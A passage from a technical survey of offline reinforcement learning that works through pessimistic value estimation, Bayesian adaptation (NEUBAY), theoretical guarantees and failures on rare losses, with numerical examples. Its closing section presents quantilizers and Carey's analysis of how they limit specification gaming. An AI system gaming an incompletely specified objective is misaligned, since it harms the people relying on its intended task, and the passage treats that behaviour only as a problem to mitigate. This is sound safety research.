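J(π, m) is the policy's return in model m, m_D is the model that matches the recorded frequencies, and D measures the difference between the two models' predictions. The policy and model m are trained together, and m is trained to lower the policy's value while keeping its predictions close to the data.

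Suppose two treatments each led to recovery, worth 10, in 90% of recorded uses and to a crisis, worth 0, in the rest. One makes up half of the records and the other 1%. Let D be the change in the recovery rate, and let its average over all records be at most ε = 0.01. The model can then lower the common treatment's recovery rate by at most 0.01/0.5, or 2 percentage points, which reduces its value from 9 to 8.8. It can lower the rare treatment's recovery rate to zero. Ni and colleagues show that a reward penalty like MOPO's approximates a softened version of this worst-case objective. 1R2R extends the adversarial approach to random outcomes.

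Value estimates can be wrong even with a perfect simulator. If each simulation lasts only a few steps, it may end in a state from which no update ever starts. The learner still uses that state's estimated value in its targets, but nothing corrects the estimate. Ni and colleagues describe earlier work by Sims and others showing that this "edge-of-reach" problem causes severe overestimation when the simulator is exact, because the penalty for model error is then zero. Sims and others addressed the problem by applying pessimism to an ensemble of Q-networks instead.

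### Averaging over possible worlds

Ni and colleagues question whether a learner should assume the worst at all. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each model that fits the data and maximizes the average return:

maximize over π the average of J(π, m), over m drawn from P(m | data)

The policy can remember what has happened since deployment, so it can work out which world it is in and adjust.

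Suppose a player has 100 pulls on two slot machines. The familiar machine pays $1 half the time. The player has no data on the other, which is equally likely to pay $1 90% or 10% of the time. A pessimist always plays the familiar machine and expects $50. A Bayesian tries the new machine ten times and then keeps whichever looks better. This earns about $90 if the new machine is good and $46 if it is bad, for an average of $68. All of the gain comes from adapting, since a player who always chose the new machine would also average $50. In a similar experiment by Ni and colleagues, the Bayesian agent did slightly worse than the pessimist when the unseen machine was worse, and much better when it was better.

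Their algorithm, NEUBAY (from "neutral Bayesian"), applies this idea to robots:

1. Train 100 dynamics models to stand in for the range of plausible worlds.
2. Pick one model at random and a recorded history to start from.
3. Simulate the policy in that model, without switching models, until the episode ends or the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset.
4. Train an actor and a critic, both with memory, on a mixture of recorded and simulated data, with no uncertainty penalty.

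Without a penalty, NEUBAY needs another defense against overestimation, and it relies on long simulations. A simulation of H steps gives the target

r̂₁ + γ r̂₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_H + γ^H Q

where the r̂'s are simulated rewards and Q is the estimated value at the end. With γ at 0.99, an error of 10 in Q contributes 9.5 to the target after 5 steps, but only 0.8 after 256. Long simulations can also accumulate model errors, so NEUBAY normalizes the models' internal features, which limits how far each predicted step can move. Most of its tasks used simulations of 64 to 512 steps, whereas MOPO typically uses 1 to 5. When Ni and colleagues stopped simulations at the 90th percentile of disagreement instead of the maximum, the average on D4RL's robot tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

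Their theorem on when the Bayesian approach wins relies on a coverage ratio. For a given model, this is its average squared error in the situations that a policy reaches, divided by its average squared error on the data. A high ratio means that the data reveal little about the errors that matter to the policy. The pessimist's coverage, C_robust, is the highest ratio of any plausible model. The Bayesian version, C_Bayes, averages the errors over all plausible models before dividing. For γ above ½, Ni and colleagues prove that there are a dataset, a set of M plausible models and a probability δ > 0 such that, with probability at least δ, the Bayesian policy's true return exceeds the pessimist's by more than

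8 r_max/(1 − γ)² × √( ln(M/δ)/n ) × ( √C_robust − √C_Bayes )

Here n is the size of the dataset. C_robust applies to the pessimist's policy, and C_Bayes is the larger of the values for the Bayesian policy and the truly best policy.

Suppose one model, with 99% probability, has errors of 0.02 where the policy goes and 0.01 on the data, and another, with 1% probability, has errors of 0.5 and 0.0001. The ratios of the first error to the second are 2 and 5,000, so the worst case is 5,000. Averaging each error across the models before dividing gives 0.0248/0.0099, or about 2.5. One unlikely model can dominate the pessimist's analysis while barely affecting the Bayesian's. The theorem shows only that such cases exist. It also assumes that the true world is among those the learner considers possible, which may not hold for a hundred networks trained on the same incomplete records.

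The benchmark results are mixed:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best competing model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL robots (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Mazes (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The competing methods in the table are all conservative. On the D4RL robot tasks, NEUBAY beat several older methods, including EDAC (76.0), MOPO (70.3) and RAMBO (68.9). MOPO's score here is nearly double the one Kidambi and colleagues reported, so averages from different papers are hard to compare. NEUBAY set new records on 7 of the 33 datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin.

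NEUBAY's success depended on the type of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. On Hopper data from a partly trained policy, adding a penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. However, penalties don't always help with narrow data. On the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero, even the smallest penalty tested cut its average score from 43.2 to 5.0.

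Adaptation explains only part of these results. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, the D4RL robot average fell from 80.1 to 75.8, but the NeoRL average rose from 64.7 to 66.8. They also tuned two settings for each dataset by running the policies in the test environment, which a hospital couldn't do.

Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit adaptation during use, and suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical. In the slot-machine example, trying the bad machine ten times lowers the total by 4 points on average. If each pull were one patient's treatment and each point a recovery, four fewer patients would recover on average.

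## What has been proved about pessimism

Disagreement between networks is only a proxy for error, and it can be zero when the error is large. Most theoretical results avoid this problem by assuming that the learner has a valid error bound for every estimate. Under that assumption, they give a lower bound on the resulting policy's performance.

### Where a policy loses value

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, study tasks with a fixed number of steps H and no discounting. A policy's shortfall is the gap between its expected return and that of the best policy, π⋆. To explain the shortfall, they define the learner's error at step h:

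ιₕ(s, a) = E[ r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) ] − Q̂ₕ(s, a)

The average uses the true probabilities but takes the learner's own estimate V̂ₕ₊₁ of the next state's value as given. ι is therefore the error from a single step, and it is positive when the learner underrates an action. The shortfall of the learned policy π̂ is exactly

−Σ E_π̂[ ιₕ ] + Σ E_π⋆[ ιₕ ] + Σ E_π⋆[ Q̂ₕ(s, π⋆) − Q̂ₕ(s, π̂) ]

where each sum runs over the H steps. Jin and colleagues call the first sum spurious correlation. It measures how much the learner overrates the actions that its own policy takes. The second sum, intrinsic uncertainty, measures how much the learner underrates the actions of the best policy. The third, optimization error, compares the two policies by the learner's own estimates, so it can't be positive if the learner always picks the action with the highest estimate.

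In the 21-action example, the greedy learner typically picks an action with an estimate of 1.87 and a true value of 0, so the first term is 1.87. Its estimate for the good action is about right, so the second term is about 0. The third term is 0.5 − 1.87 = −1.37. The three terms add up to 0.5, which is the difference in true value between the good action and the one the learner picked.

The first term is large because the policy and the errors come from the same data, which is the selection effect that Smith and Winkler described.

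### Pessimistic value iteration

A ξ-uncertainty quantifier is a margin Γₕ(s, a) for each step, state and action. With probability at least 1 − ξ, every estimate of r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) must lie within its margin of the true average, all at the same time. Given such margins, Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), works backward from the last step:

1. Set the value of every state after the last step to 0.
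2. At step h, estimate the average of r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) for each state and action, and compute the margin Γₕ.
3. Subtract the margin from the estimate.
4. Raise any negative result to 0, and lower any result above H − h + 1 to that number. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn less or more than this in the remaining steps.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value V̂ₕ.
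6. Move to step h − 1 and repeat from line 2 until the first step is done.

Suppose there are two steps and only the second earns a reward. Treatment A leads to a common state where the best action has an estimated reward of 0.6 and a margin of 0.1. Treatment B leads to a rare state where the best action has an estimated reward of 0.9 and a margin of 0.6. Subtracting the margins gives the two states values of 0.5 and 0.3. If both treatments have a margin of 0.05 at the first step, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.25. PEVI picks A even though both treatments are equally well recorded, because B leads to a poorly recorded state.

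Jin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

shortfall ≤ 2 Σ E_π⋆[ Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ]

The proof supposes that all the margins hold and bounds the three terms in turn:

1. An estimate exceeds the true average by at most Γ. After PEVI subtracts Γ, the result can't exceed the true average, so ι is never negative. Raising negative results to 0 doesn't change this, since the true average can't be negative either.
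2. An estimate also falls short of the true average by at most Γ. Subtracting another Γ leaves it at most 2Γ too low, so ι is at most 2Γ.
3. Since ι is never negative, the spurious-correlation term is zero or less.
4. Since ι is at most 2Γ, the intrinsic-uncertainty term is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path of the best policy.
5. PEVI picks the highest score in every state, so the optimization error is zero or less.

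The bound includes only the uncertainty margins for actions along the best policy's path, even though the learner doesn't know which path is best.

### The 21 actions with a margin

Suppose the learner in the 21-action example subtracts 3/√N from each estimate, where N is the number of recorded outcomes for that action. The good action's estimate falls by 0.3 to about 0.2. Each of the other estimates falls by 3, so the learner can prefer one of those actions only if its single recorded outcome was above about 3.2. The probability of that is 0.0007 for one action and about 0.014 for at least one of the twenty.

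The pessimistic learner is therefore wrong about 1.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the greedy learner, and the average loss falls from 0.5 to 0.007. With a smaller margin of 1/√N, the pessimistic learner would still be wrong 81% of the time, and with 2/√N it would be wrong 20% of the time.

All 21 margins hold at once with probability 0.94. When they do, the theorem's argument guarantees a loss of at most twice the good action's margin, or 0.6. This bound is uninformative because even the worst possible choice loses only 0.5. With 10,000 records of the good action, the bound falls to 0.06, even if every other action still has a single record.

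### Coverage of one good policy

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, derive the benefit of pessimism from a bound that applies to any choice based on estimates. Let f(x) be the true value of option x, f̂(x) its estimate, and x⋆ the best option. Choosing the option with the highest estimate loses at most

min over x of { [ f(x⋆) − f(x) ] + [ f(x) − f̂(x) ] } + max over x of [ f̂(x) − f(x) ]

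The first part is small if there is at least one good option that the estimates don't underrate much. The second part is small only if the estimates don't overrate any option much. Overestimates and underestimates of the same size therefore do different amounts of damage.

Now let each option be a policy π with an uncertainty u(π), and let the learner subtract α times that uncertainty. With high probability, the shortfall is at most

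min over π of { [ V(π⋆) − V(π) ] + (1 + α) u(π) } + (1 − α) max over π of u(π)

Suppose the best policy has an uncertainty of 0.1 and some other policy has an uncertainty of 5. Without pessimism (α = 0), the best policy gives a bound of 0.1 + 5 = 5.1. The bound falls to 2.65 at α = 0.5 and to 0.2 under full pessimism (α = 1), which removes the other policy's uncertainty from the bound. However, Buckman and colleagues note that the best α usually lies between 0 and 1.

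A bound of 5.1 is only a worst case, but Buckman and colleagues expect ordinary problems to come close to it. Most tasks have far more bad policies than good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them. Some policies whose value is uncertain will look excellent by chance, and those will usually be bad.

They also treat behavior constraints as pessimism with a crude measure of uncertainty, the distance from the recorded policy. This distance doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so a constrained method has no guarantee of finding the best policy even with infinite data. In their version, the method becomes pure imitation once α reaches 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

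The usual measure of coverage compares where a policy goes with where the data are. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of its time that policy π spends on state s and action a, with later steps discounted, and let d_data(s, a) be that pair's share of the dataset. The **single-policy concentrability** of π is

C(π) = the largest value of d_π(s, a) / d_data(s, a), over all states and actions

In the 21-action example, 100 of the dataset's 120 outcomes come from the good action. A policy that always takes the good action has C = 1/(100/120) = 1.2, while one that always takes the same other action has C = 1/(1/120) = 120. If the data never include something that π does, C(π) is infinite.

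Jiang and Xie show that, without pessimism, the standard bound on the shortfall grows with the square root of the largest C(π) of any policy the learner might choose. With pessimism, it grows with the square root of C(π) for any one policy the user wants to compete with. In the example, this replaces √120 with √1.2, a tenfold improvement. If the data don't cover the best policy, the guarantee still applies to the best policy they do cover.

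Covering every policy can be impossible. Jiang and Xie describe a task in which every sequence of choices leads to a different state. With two actions and 120 decisions, the largest C is at least 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶, whatever the dataset. Hospital data has better coverage than this because patients' states overlap, but no hospital's records cover every possible policy well.

Limiting how often a policy departs from the data doesn't guarantee good coverage either. Suppose a policy never gives any treatment more than 1.1 times as often as the clinicians did. A particular sequence of 120 treatments can still be up to 1.1¹²⁰ (more than 90,000) times as likely under the policy as in the data. Jiang and Xie therefore regard a penalty on action probabilities as a weak way to keep a policy near the data in long tasks.

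### When copying does better

In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues ask whether one algorithm can handle both expert data and mixed data. Their C⋆, the concentrability of the best policy, is 1 when the data come entirely from that policy and rises as more of the data come from other policies.

For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, they first show that choosing the highest average can fail with any amount of data. For every dataset size of at least 500, there is a problem with two actions in which this rule loses nearly 0.3 on average. Choosing the highest lower confidence bound instead gives an average loss of at most about

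√( C⋆ log(2N|A|) / N )

where N is the size of the whole dataset and |A| is the number of actions. When C⋆ is at least 2, no rule can have a worst-case loss much below √(C⋆/N), so pessimism is optimal there up to the logarithm.

When C⋆ is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data, so a learner can take the most common action. This rule's average loss shrinks exponentially with N. With C⋆ at 1.5 and 500 records, that loss is at most about 10⁻¹³, while √(C⋆/N) is 0.055. C⋆ is also below 2 in the 21-action example, where taking the most common action is right every time and pessimism is right 98.6% of the time.

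Copying fails completely when C⋆ is above 2. In the earlier example, drug A was best but went to only 5% of patients, so always giving it has a concentrability of 20. A learner that doesn't know C⋆ can't choose between the two rules with confidence, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the margin is optimal both when C⋆ is below 2 and when it is above 2. Pessimism becomes copying when the margin is very large and greedy choice when it is very small.

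This conflict disappears in problems with two or more states but still only one decision. There, pessimism has an average loss of at most about

√( S(C⋆ − 1) / N ) + S/N

where S is the number of states and the formula leaves out logarithms. With expert data, C⋆ is 1 and only S/N remains. For 10 states and 10,000 records, that is 0.001. With C⋆ at 2, the bound is about 0.033. The same margin is optimal in both cases. For longer tasks, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a similar speedup near C⋆ = 1 but leave the exact rate as a conjecture.

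The constants in such proofs are far from practical. Their algorithm for these problems subtracts

√( 2000 log(2S|A|/δ) / N(s, a) )

where δ is the allowed chance of failure and N(s, a) is the number of records of the action in that state. With one state, 21 actions and δ = 1/120, an action with 100 records loses 13 points, although rewards never exceed 1. The differences between margins would then swamp the estimates, and the learner would choose the most common action. Anyone who uses a smaller margin, such as 3/√N, needs a separate argument that it is large enough.

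### Pessimism about whole value functions

PEVI lowers the estimate for every state and action separately, which can be more pessimistic than the data justify. Suppose a treatment plan earns 0.5 + θ in the morning and 0.5 − θ in the evening, and the data show only that θ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Lowering each estimate separately gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which assumes that θ is −0.2 in the morning and 0.2 in the evening. But θ is the same at both times, so the plan always earns 1.

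Xie, Cheng and colleagues, in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by considering whole value functions. For each policy, they keep every function that fits the data well, and judge the policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it at the starting state s₀:

maximize over π the minimum of f(s₀, π), over functions f with E(f, π) ≤ ε

To define E, let L(g, f) be the average squared gap between g(s, a) and the target r + γ f(s′, π) over the records. Then

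E(f, π) = L(f, f) − min over g of L(g, f)

The subtraction is necessary because outcomes are random. Even the correct value function has a large squared gap if the next state varies a lot. The second term estimates how much of the gap comes from this randomness, and subtracting the term removes that amount.

Their bound on the shortfall relative to any policy π is roughly

V_max / (1 − γ) × √( C log(|F||Π|/δ) / n )

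Here V_max is the largest possible return, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of value functions and policies, and n is the number of records. C is a version of the policy's concentrability that counts a gap in the data only if it affects how well the functions in F can fit. For linear problems with few actions, the method needs fewer records than PEVI by a factor equal to the number of features. Xie and colleagues also prove that the learned policy can't be much worse than the behavior policy, since the data always cover the policy that produced them.

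*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) makes the comparison in a simpler setting, where each problem involves only one decision. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner keeps a set of plausible weights. Bellman-consistent pessimism makes one worst-case choice of weights for the whole policy, while PEVI in effect chooses different worst-case weights in each state, as in the morning and evening example. PEVI's guarantee is looser, but it holds for any mix of patients, whereas the Bellman-consistent guarantee holds for a mix specified in advance.

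The shape of the plausible set also matters. Bellman-consistent pessimism corresponds to a ball around the estimate, after rescaling by how well the data cover each direction. Li and colleagues show that a box is never worse than the ball, apart from logarithmic factors, and that only the box is optimal for every class of problem they consider. When the problem fits in a table, using the box means subtracting a margin proportional to 1/√N.

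Finding the worst value function is hard with neural networks. Jiang and Xie note that practical versions of Bellman-consistent pessimism use ordinary bootstrapped updates instead, so the proof no longer applies. PEVI is easier to adapt, but nobody has a reliable margin for each output of a deep network. A common workaround treats the network's last layer as a fixed set of features and uses the margin for linear models, but the proof doesn't cover this either. Training a separate policy network efficiently and with good coverage guarantees is still an open problem.

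### What no algorithm can do

Jin and colleagues show that the remaining uncertainty about the best policy is unavoidable. They do so for linear models, where a known list of d features φ(s, a) determines both the expected reward and the transition probabilities through weighted sums. There, PEVI's margin is

Γₕ(s, a) = β √( φᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ ), with Λₕ = I + Σ φφᵀ over the records of step h

The margin is small when many recorded cases have similar features. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the margin is β/√(N + 1).

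The lower bound comes from a task in which only the first action matters. It leads to either a good state, which earns 1 point at every later step, or a bad state, which earns nothing. Suppose the action is a choice between two treatments that lead to the good state 50% and 55% of the time, with 100 records of each. The worse treatment will look better in the data about a quarter of the time. With 119 steps left, choosing it loses about 6 points on average. Every algorithm has this problem, because the data barely distinguish this case from one with the two treatments swapped.

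For any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a dataset on which its shortfall is at least a constant times the sum of √(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ) along the best policy's path. PEVI's upper bound is the same sum multiplied by 2β, so Jin and colleagues call PEVI optimal up to factors of the dimension d and the horizon H. Those factors aren't small, since β is proportional to dH. With 10 features and 120 steps, dH is 1,200.

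For more general value functions, the proofs require that the learner's class of functions contain the correct one and satisfy **Bellman completeness**, which means that updating any function in the class must produce another function in the class. A larger network can make this condition harder to meet, because the class must also contain the update of each function the network adds.

Researchers have proved that some such extra condition is necessary. Jiang and Xie describe a 2021 result by Foster and others showing that estimating a policy's value accurately can require an impractical amount of data even when the class contains the correct value function and the data cover the policy well (C(π) is bounded). This also makes tuning difficult. If one of two candidate value functions is guaranteed to be exactly right, the standard methods can't identify which one. One method can, by grouping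 states and actions to which both candidates give similar values, but it requires a stronger and more complicated form of coverage.

In his 2025 survey, Steier reports that theorists have settled how much data is needed for problems that fit in a table. One remaining gap is what happens when the model is somewhat wrong, as any model of a patient will be. He warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary neural-network features can produce misleading confidence. When coverage is poor, he recommends estimating a range for a policy's value and delaying deployment until more data are available.

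### Optimistic rules can be optimal too

A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a substantially better worst-case guarantee. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021), Xiao, Wu and colleagues show that several kinds of rule can meet this standard in problems with a single decision. These include pessimistic rules, which subtract a margin from each estimate, as well as rules that add a margin or leave the estimates unchanged.

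A change to the 21-action example shows how this is possible. Suppose one of the twenty actions with a single record is worth 2. The greedy learner picks it about 56% of the time and loses 0.88 on average, while the pessimistic learner picks it 12% of the time and loses 1.33. The greedy learner did far worse than the pessimistic one in the original example, but it lost only 0.5 there. The greedy learner therefore has the smaller worst-case loss across the two examples.

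Xiao and colleagues therefore propose a weighted criterion that takes into account how hard it is to estimate the value of the best action. A rule gets less blame for missing an action that the data hardly describe. If difficulty is the standard error of the best action's estimate, it is 0.1 in the original example and 1 in the changed one. Dividing each loss by the difficulty gives:

| Rule | Best action has 100 records | Best action has 1 record | Worse case |
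|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 0.88 | 5 |
| Pessimistic | 0.07 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Pessimism does best by this measure, and the general theory supports it in the same way. The case for pessimism therefore depends on wanting to do well when the data describe a good option well. Someone who expects the best option to be rare in the data has less reason to use it. Ni and colleagues found something similar for Bayesian learners that can adapt after deployment.

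Cautious rules with different objectives can make different choices. Suppose one treatment's value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and another's between 0.3 and 0.9. A learner that maximizes the worst-case value would choose the first treatment. But the first could be worse than the second by as much as 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, while the second could be worse than the first by at most 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. A learner that minimizes the worst-case regret would therefore choose the second.

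Jiang and Xie also describe maximizing the worst-case improvement over a reference policy, such as current practice. If the true environment is in the learner's set of plausible environments, the resulting policy is never worse than the reference. A hospital may find that more useful than a guarantee about the best policy.

### What the proofs assume

The main proofs differ in how the data arise and in what the learner must be able to represent:

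| Proof | Rewards | Data | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Between 0 and 1 at each step | Anyone may choose the actions, even adaptively | Valid margins everywhere; linear rewards and transitions in the linear version |
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | Between 0 and 1 | Independent draws of states and actions | A finite table |
| Xie and colleagues | Between 0 and a known maximum | Independent draws of states and actions | A class that is approximately Bellman complete and contains a good fit for every policy |
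| Li and colleagues | Random variation with a known limit on its tails | Fixed states and actions, independent rewards | Linear in known features |

The proofs all require that, given the recorded state and action, the recorded outcomes follow the same process that the policy will face. Jin and colleagues call such a dataset compliant. Hospital records violate this condition if clinicians gave vasopressin to sicker patients for reasons that the 14 features don't capture. More records would then narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

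The guarantees concern expected return, so they don't limit how bad a policy's worst outcomes can be. An unlucky dataset can still lead to a bad policy, because three of the guarantees hold only with a stated probability over possible datasets, and Rashidinejad and colleagues bound only the average loss across datasets.

A known range for rewards, or a known limit on their tails, is what allows a margin to shrink as records accumulate. For independent rewards whose highest and lowest possible values differ by R, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

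R √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

With 100 records and δ at 0.05, the margin is 0.14 if the range R is 1 and 14 if R is 100. The user has to supply R, because records of ordinary outcomes don't reveal the largest possible loss. If the user sets R too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

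## Rare losses on well-sampled actions

A hypothetical choice between two actions shows how the usual defenses handle a loss that hasn't happened yet. Each use of action A earns 1 point, with a 1 in 500 chance of losing 1,000 points instead. Its average reward is 0.998 − 2, or about −1. Action B always earns 0.5 points.

Suppose the dataset has 200 records of A and 50 of B for this choice. The chance that A never caused a loss in 200 uses is 0.998²⁰⁰, or 67%. In those datasets, A has a recorded average of 1 and a variance of zero. Another 27% of datasets contain exactly one loss, which lowers the average to −4.0, so a greedy learner would reject A. The recorded average is an unbiased estimate, but in about two-thirds of datasets it is 2 points too high, which is enough to make a greedy learner choose A over B.

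With several such actions, a mistake is almost certain. If there are ten actions like A, each with its own 200 records, there is a 99.998% chance that at least one has no rare loss in its records, and a greedy learner will then pick one of those over B.

### The usual defenses on a clean record

When the data contain no loss, the methods from earlier sections give these scores:

| Method | Score for A | Score for B |
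|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average minus 3/√N | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Average minus three standard errors, estimated from the data | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lowest estimate in an ensemble that fits the records | 1 | 0.5 |
| CQL, log-sum-exp form with α = 1 | 1.09 | 0.12 |

All of them rank A above B. The 3/√N margin and CQL widen A's lead, because they penalize B more for having fewer records. Under the 3/√N margin, A would still rank first even if the learner used B's exact payoff with no penalty.

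The 3/√N margin worked in the 21-action example because the outcomes there had a standard deviation of 1. Jin and colleagues assume the same noise in their single-decision example. The true standard deviation of A's payoffs is about 45, so three standard errors would be 9.5 points, and subtracting that would rule A out. But A's 200 records are identical, so nobody could calculate that standard deviation from them.

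Jin and colleagues' guarantee requires a margin wide enough to contain the true average with a stated probability. With 200 records, A's recorded average can be 1, −4.0, −9.0 and so on, all at least 2 points from the true average, so a margin of 0.21 is never wide enough. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its condition isn't met.

The networks in an ensemble would probably agree about A, because its 200 recorded payoffs are identical. Training each network on a different random resample of the records wouldn't help, because every resample of A's records would also contain only 1s. Learned simulators have the same problem. MOPO's models would predict a payoff of 1 with almost no spread, and MOReL's would agree with one another. An ensemble could do better if similar actions had caused losses in other states, since some networks might generalize from those losses. Even a method that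 maximizes CVaR, the average over the worst tenth of outcomes, would score A at 1 if it relied on these records alone.

Behavior constraints don't help much either, because A is the most common action in these data. Cloning takes A 80% of the time, a KL penalty with α = 1 raises this to 87%, and a support constraint lets the policy take A every time.

### CQL and the collector's own exposure

Theorem 3.5 of Kumar and colleagues, which expresses CQL as a penalty on distance from the behavior policy, shows how far CQL would move. Let p be the probability that the learned policy takes A. With a single decision, γ is 0, and the policy maximizes

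0.5 + 0.5p − 6.25α(p − 0.8)²

The first two terms are the policy's average payoff according to the records, and the last is the penalty. The best choice is

p = min(1, 0.8 + 0.04/α)

| α | Probability of A | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 100% | −1.00 |
| 0.4 | 90% | −0.85 |
| 1 | 84% | −0.76 |
| 5 | 81% | −0.71 |
| Very large | 80% | −0.70 |

More pessimism moves the policy closer to the data collector's behavior, but never reduces its use of A below the collector's 80%. Always taking B would earn 0.5.

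The penalty also makes the learner shift away from A less when a loss appears in the data. If the 200 records include one loss, A's recorded average is −4.0, and a greedy learner would never choose A. CQL with α = 1 would still choose it 44% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues' theory allows for large losses through R_max, a bound on the size of any reward. The α that guarantees a low value estimate grows in proportion to R_max, so someone who sees only payoffs of 1 and 0.5 and sets R_max to 1 will choose an α 1,000 times too small. A large enough α would keep the policy close to the data, but the theory guarantees safe improvement only relative to the behavior policy, which in this example appears to earn 0.9 per decision but actually loses 0.7.

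### The rule of three

A learner that knows how large the loss could be can reject A without having seen it. If a loss has probability p, the chance of seeing none in N independent uses is (1 − p)^N. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 uses without a loss, the rule gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 3/200, or 1.5%. The true probability of 0.2% is well below that limit.

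Suppose A's reward is also known to be 1 whenever it isn't −1,000. A's average reward is then 1 − 1,001p, which could be as low as −14. A cautious learner therefore picks B, which always gives 0.5.

This caution requires a lot of data. To certify that A's average is above 0.5, the learner needs 3,003/N to be below 0.5, which takes about 6,000 uses without a loss. A harmless action that always pays 1 would have to pass the same test, since its first 200 records are identical to A's. A good action can fail this test even with 6,000 records. For example, an action that loses 1,000 once in 5,000 uses averages 0.8, which beats B, but it has only a 30% chance of getting through 6,000 uses without a loss.

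The limit also assumes that the action was chosen in advance. If the learner picks the best of ten actions after looking at the data, all ten limits must hold at once. Dividing the 5% error chance equally among them replaces the 3 with −ln 0.005, or about 5.3, and raises the requirement to about 10,600 clean records.

### Choosing the range

Most of this protection comes from the assumed size of the loss. With the same 200 clean records, different assumptions give very different results:

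| Assumed worst loss | Lowest plausible average for A | Clean records needed to beat B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 66 |
| 100 | −0.5 | 606 |
| 1,000 | −14 | 6,006 |
| 10,000 | −149 | 60,006 |

A learner that assumes a worst loss of 10 would choose A. It would switch to B at an assumed worst loss of about 32, and nothing in the dataset shows whether the true worst loss is above or below that.

Hoeffding's inequality needs only the range of possible payoffs, which is 1,001 here. Since only overestimates matter in this case, the one-sided version is enough, and its margin at 95% confidence is

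1,001 × √( ln 20 / 400 ) ≈ 87

A's score falls to −86, which is below B's. But the same margin would apply to any action with 200 records and the same assumed range, including a harmless one. A harmless action that always yields a reward of 1 would need about 6 million records to score higher than B. The rule of three requires only 6,000 because it also relies on knowing that there is just one possible loss and that every other outcome yields 1.

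With the Hoeffding margin, the learner rejects A only because it knows B's payoff for certain. If B might also lose 1,000, its margin from 50 records would be 173, and the learner would prefer A again. A user who assumes a wide range of payoffs therefore also needs a fallback whose safety they can establish from other evidence, such as a drug's chemistry or a long history elsewhere.

A Bayesian learner has to make a similar assumption about probabilities. Suppose its prior puts the chance of a loss at one in 1,000 per use, with the weight of 1,000 earlier records. After 200 uses without a loss, the estimate falls to one in 1,200, which gives A an estimated average of 0.17, and the learner picks B. If the prior is instead one in 10,000, with the weight of 10,000 records, the same 200 uses give A an estimated average of 0.90, and the learner picks A.

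### Capping how often a policy uses an action

A different kind of protection requires no estimate of the loss at all. Suppose the learned policy π takes no action more than C times as often as the behavior policy μ did. If c(a) is the expected harm from action a, and harm is never negative, then

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ C Σ μ(a) c(a)

Every term on the left is at most C times the matching term on the right, so expected harm in a single decision grows at most C-fold, even if the harm has never appeared in the data or been anticipated. For a single decision, the smallest such C is the policy's concentrability, which here limits expected harm even when the value estimates are wrong.

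How much this helps depends on how often the collector used A. If the collector took A 80% of the time, a policy that always takes A uses it only 1.25 times as often, so even a tight cap permits it. Average harm rises only from 1.6 to 2 points per decision, because the collector was already taking most of the risk. If the collector took A only 1% of the time, a cap of C = 10 would limit the learned policy to taking A 10% of the time.

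Quantilizers use the same logic. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them as a safer alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the method. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each action, sorts the actions by estimated value, and picks at random from the top slice. If the slice is the top 10%, no action becomes more than 10 times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected loss is at most 10 times as high. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on expected loss.

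If people take A 1% of the time and B 99%, the top tenth consists of all the uses of A plus some of the uses of B. The quantilizer therefore takes A 10% of the time and earns 0.35 on average. Copying people would earn 0.48, and maximizing would earn −1. The quantilizer does worse here than copying people because the estimate that ranks the actions is wrong, but it does far better than maximizing.

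Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides each action's true value into an explicit part, which the designer wrote down, and a hidden part. Suppose the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k under the base distribution. A quantilizer that uses the top fraction q then earns at least its average explicit value minus k/q. In the last example, if the recorded averages serve as the explicit values, k is 0.02 and the guarantee is 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35, which is what the quantilizer earns.

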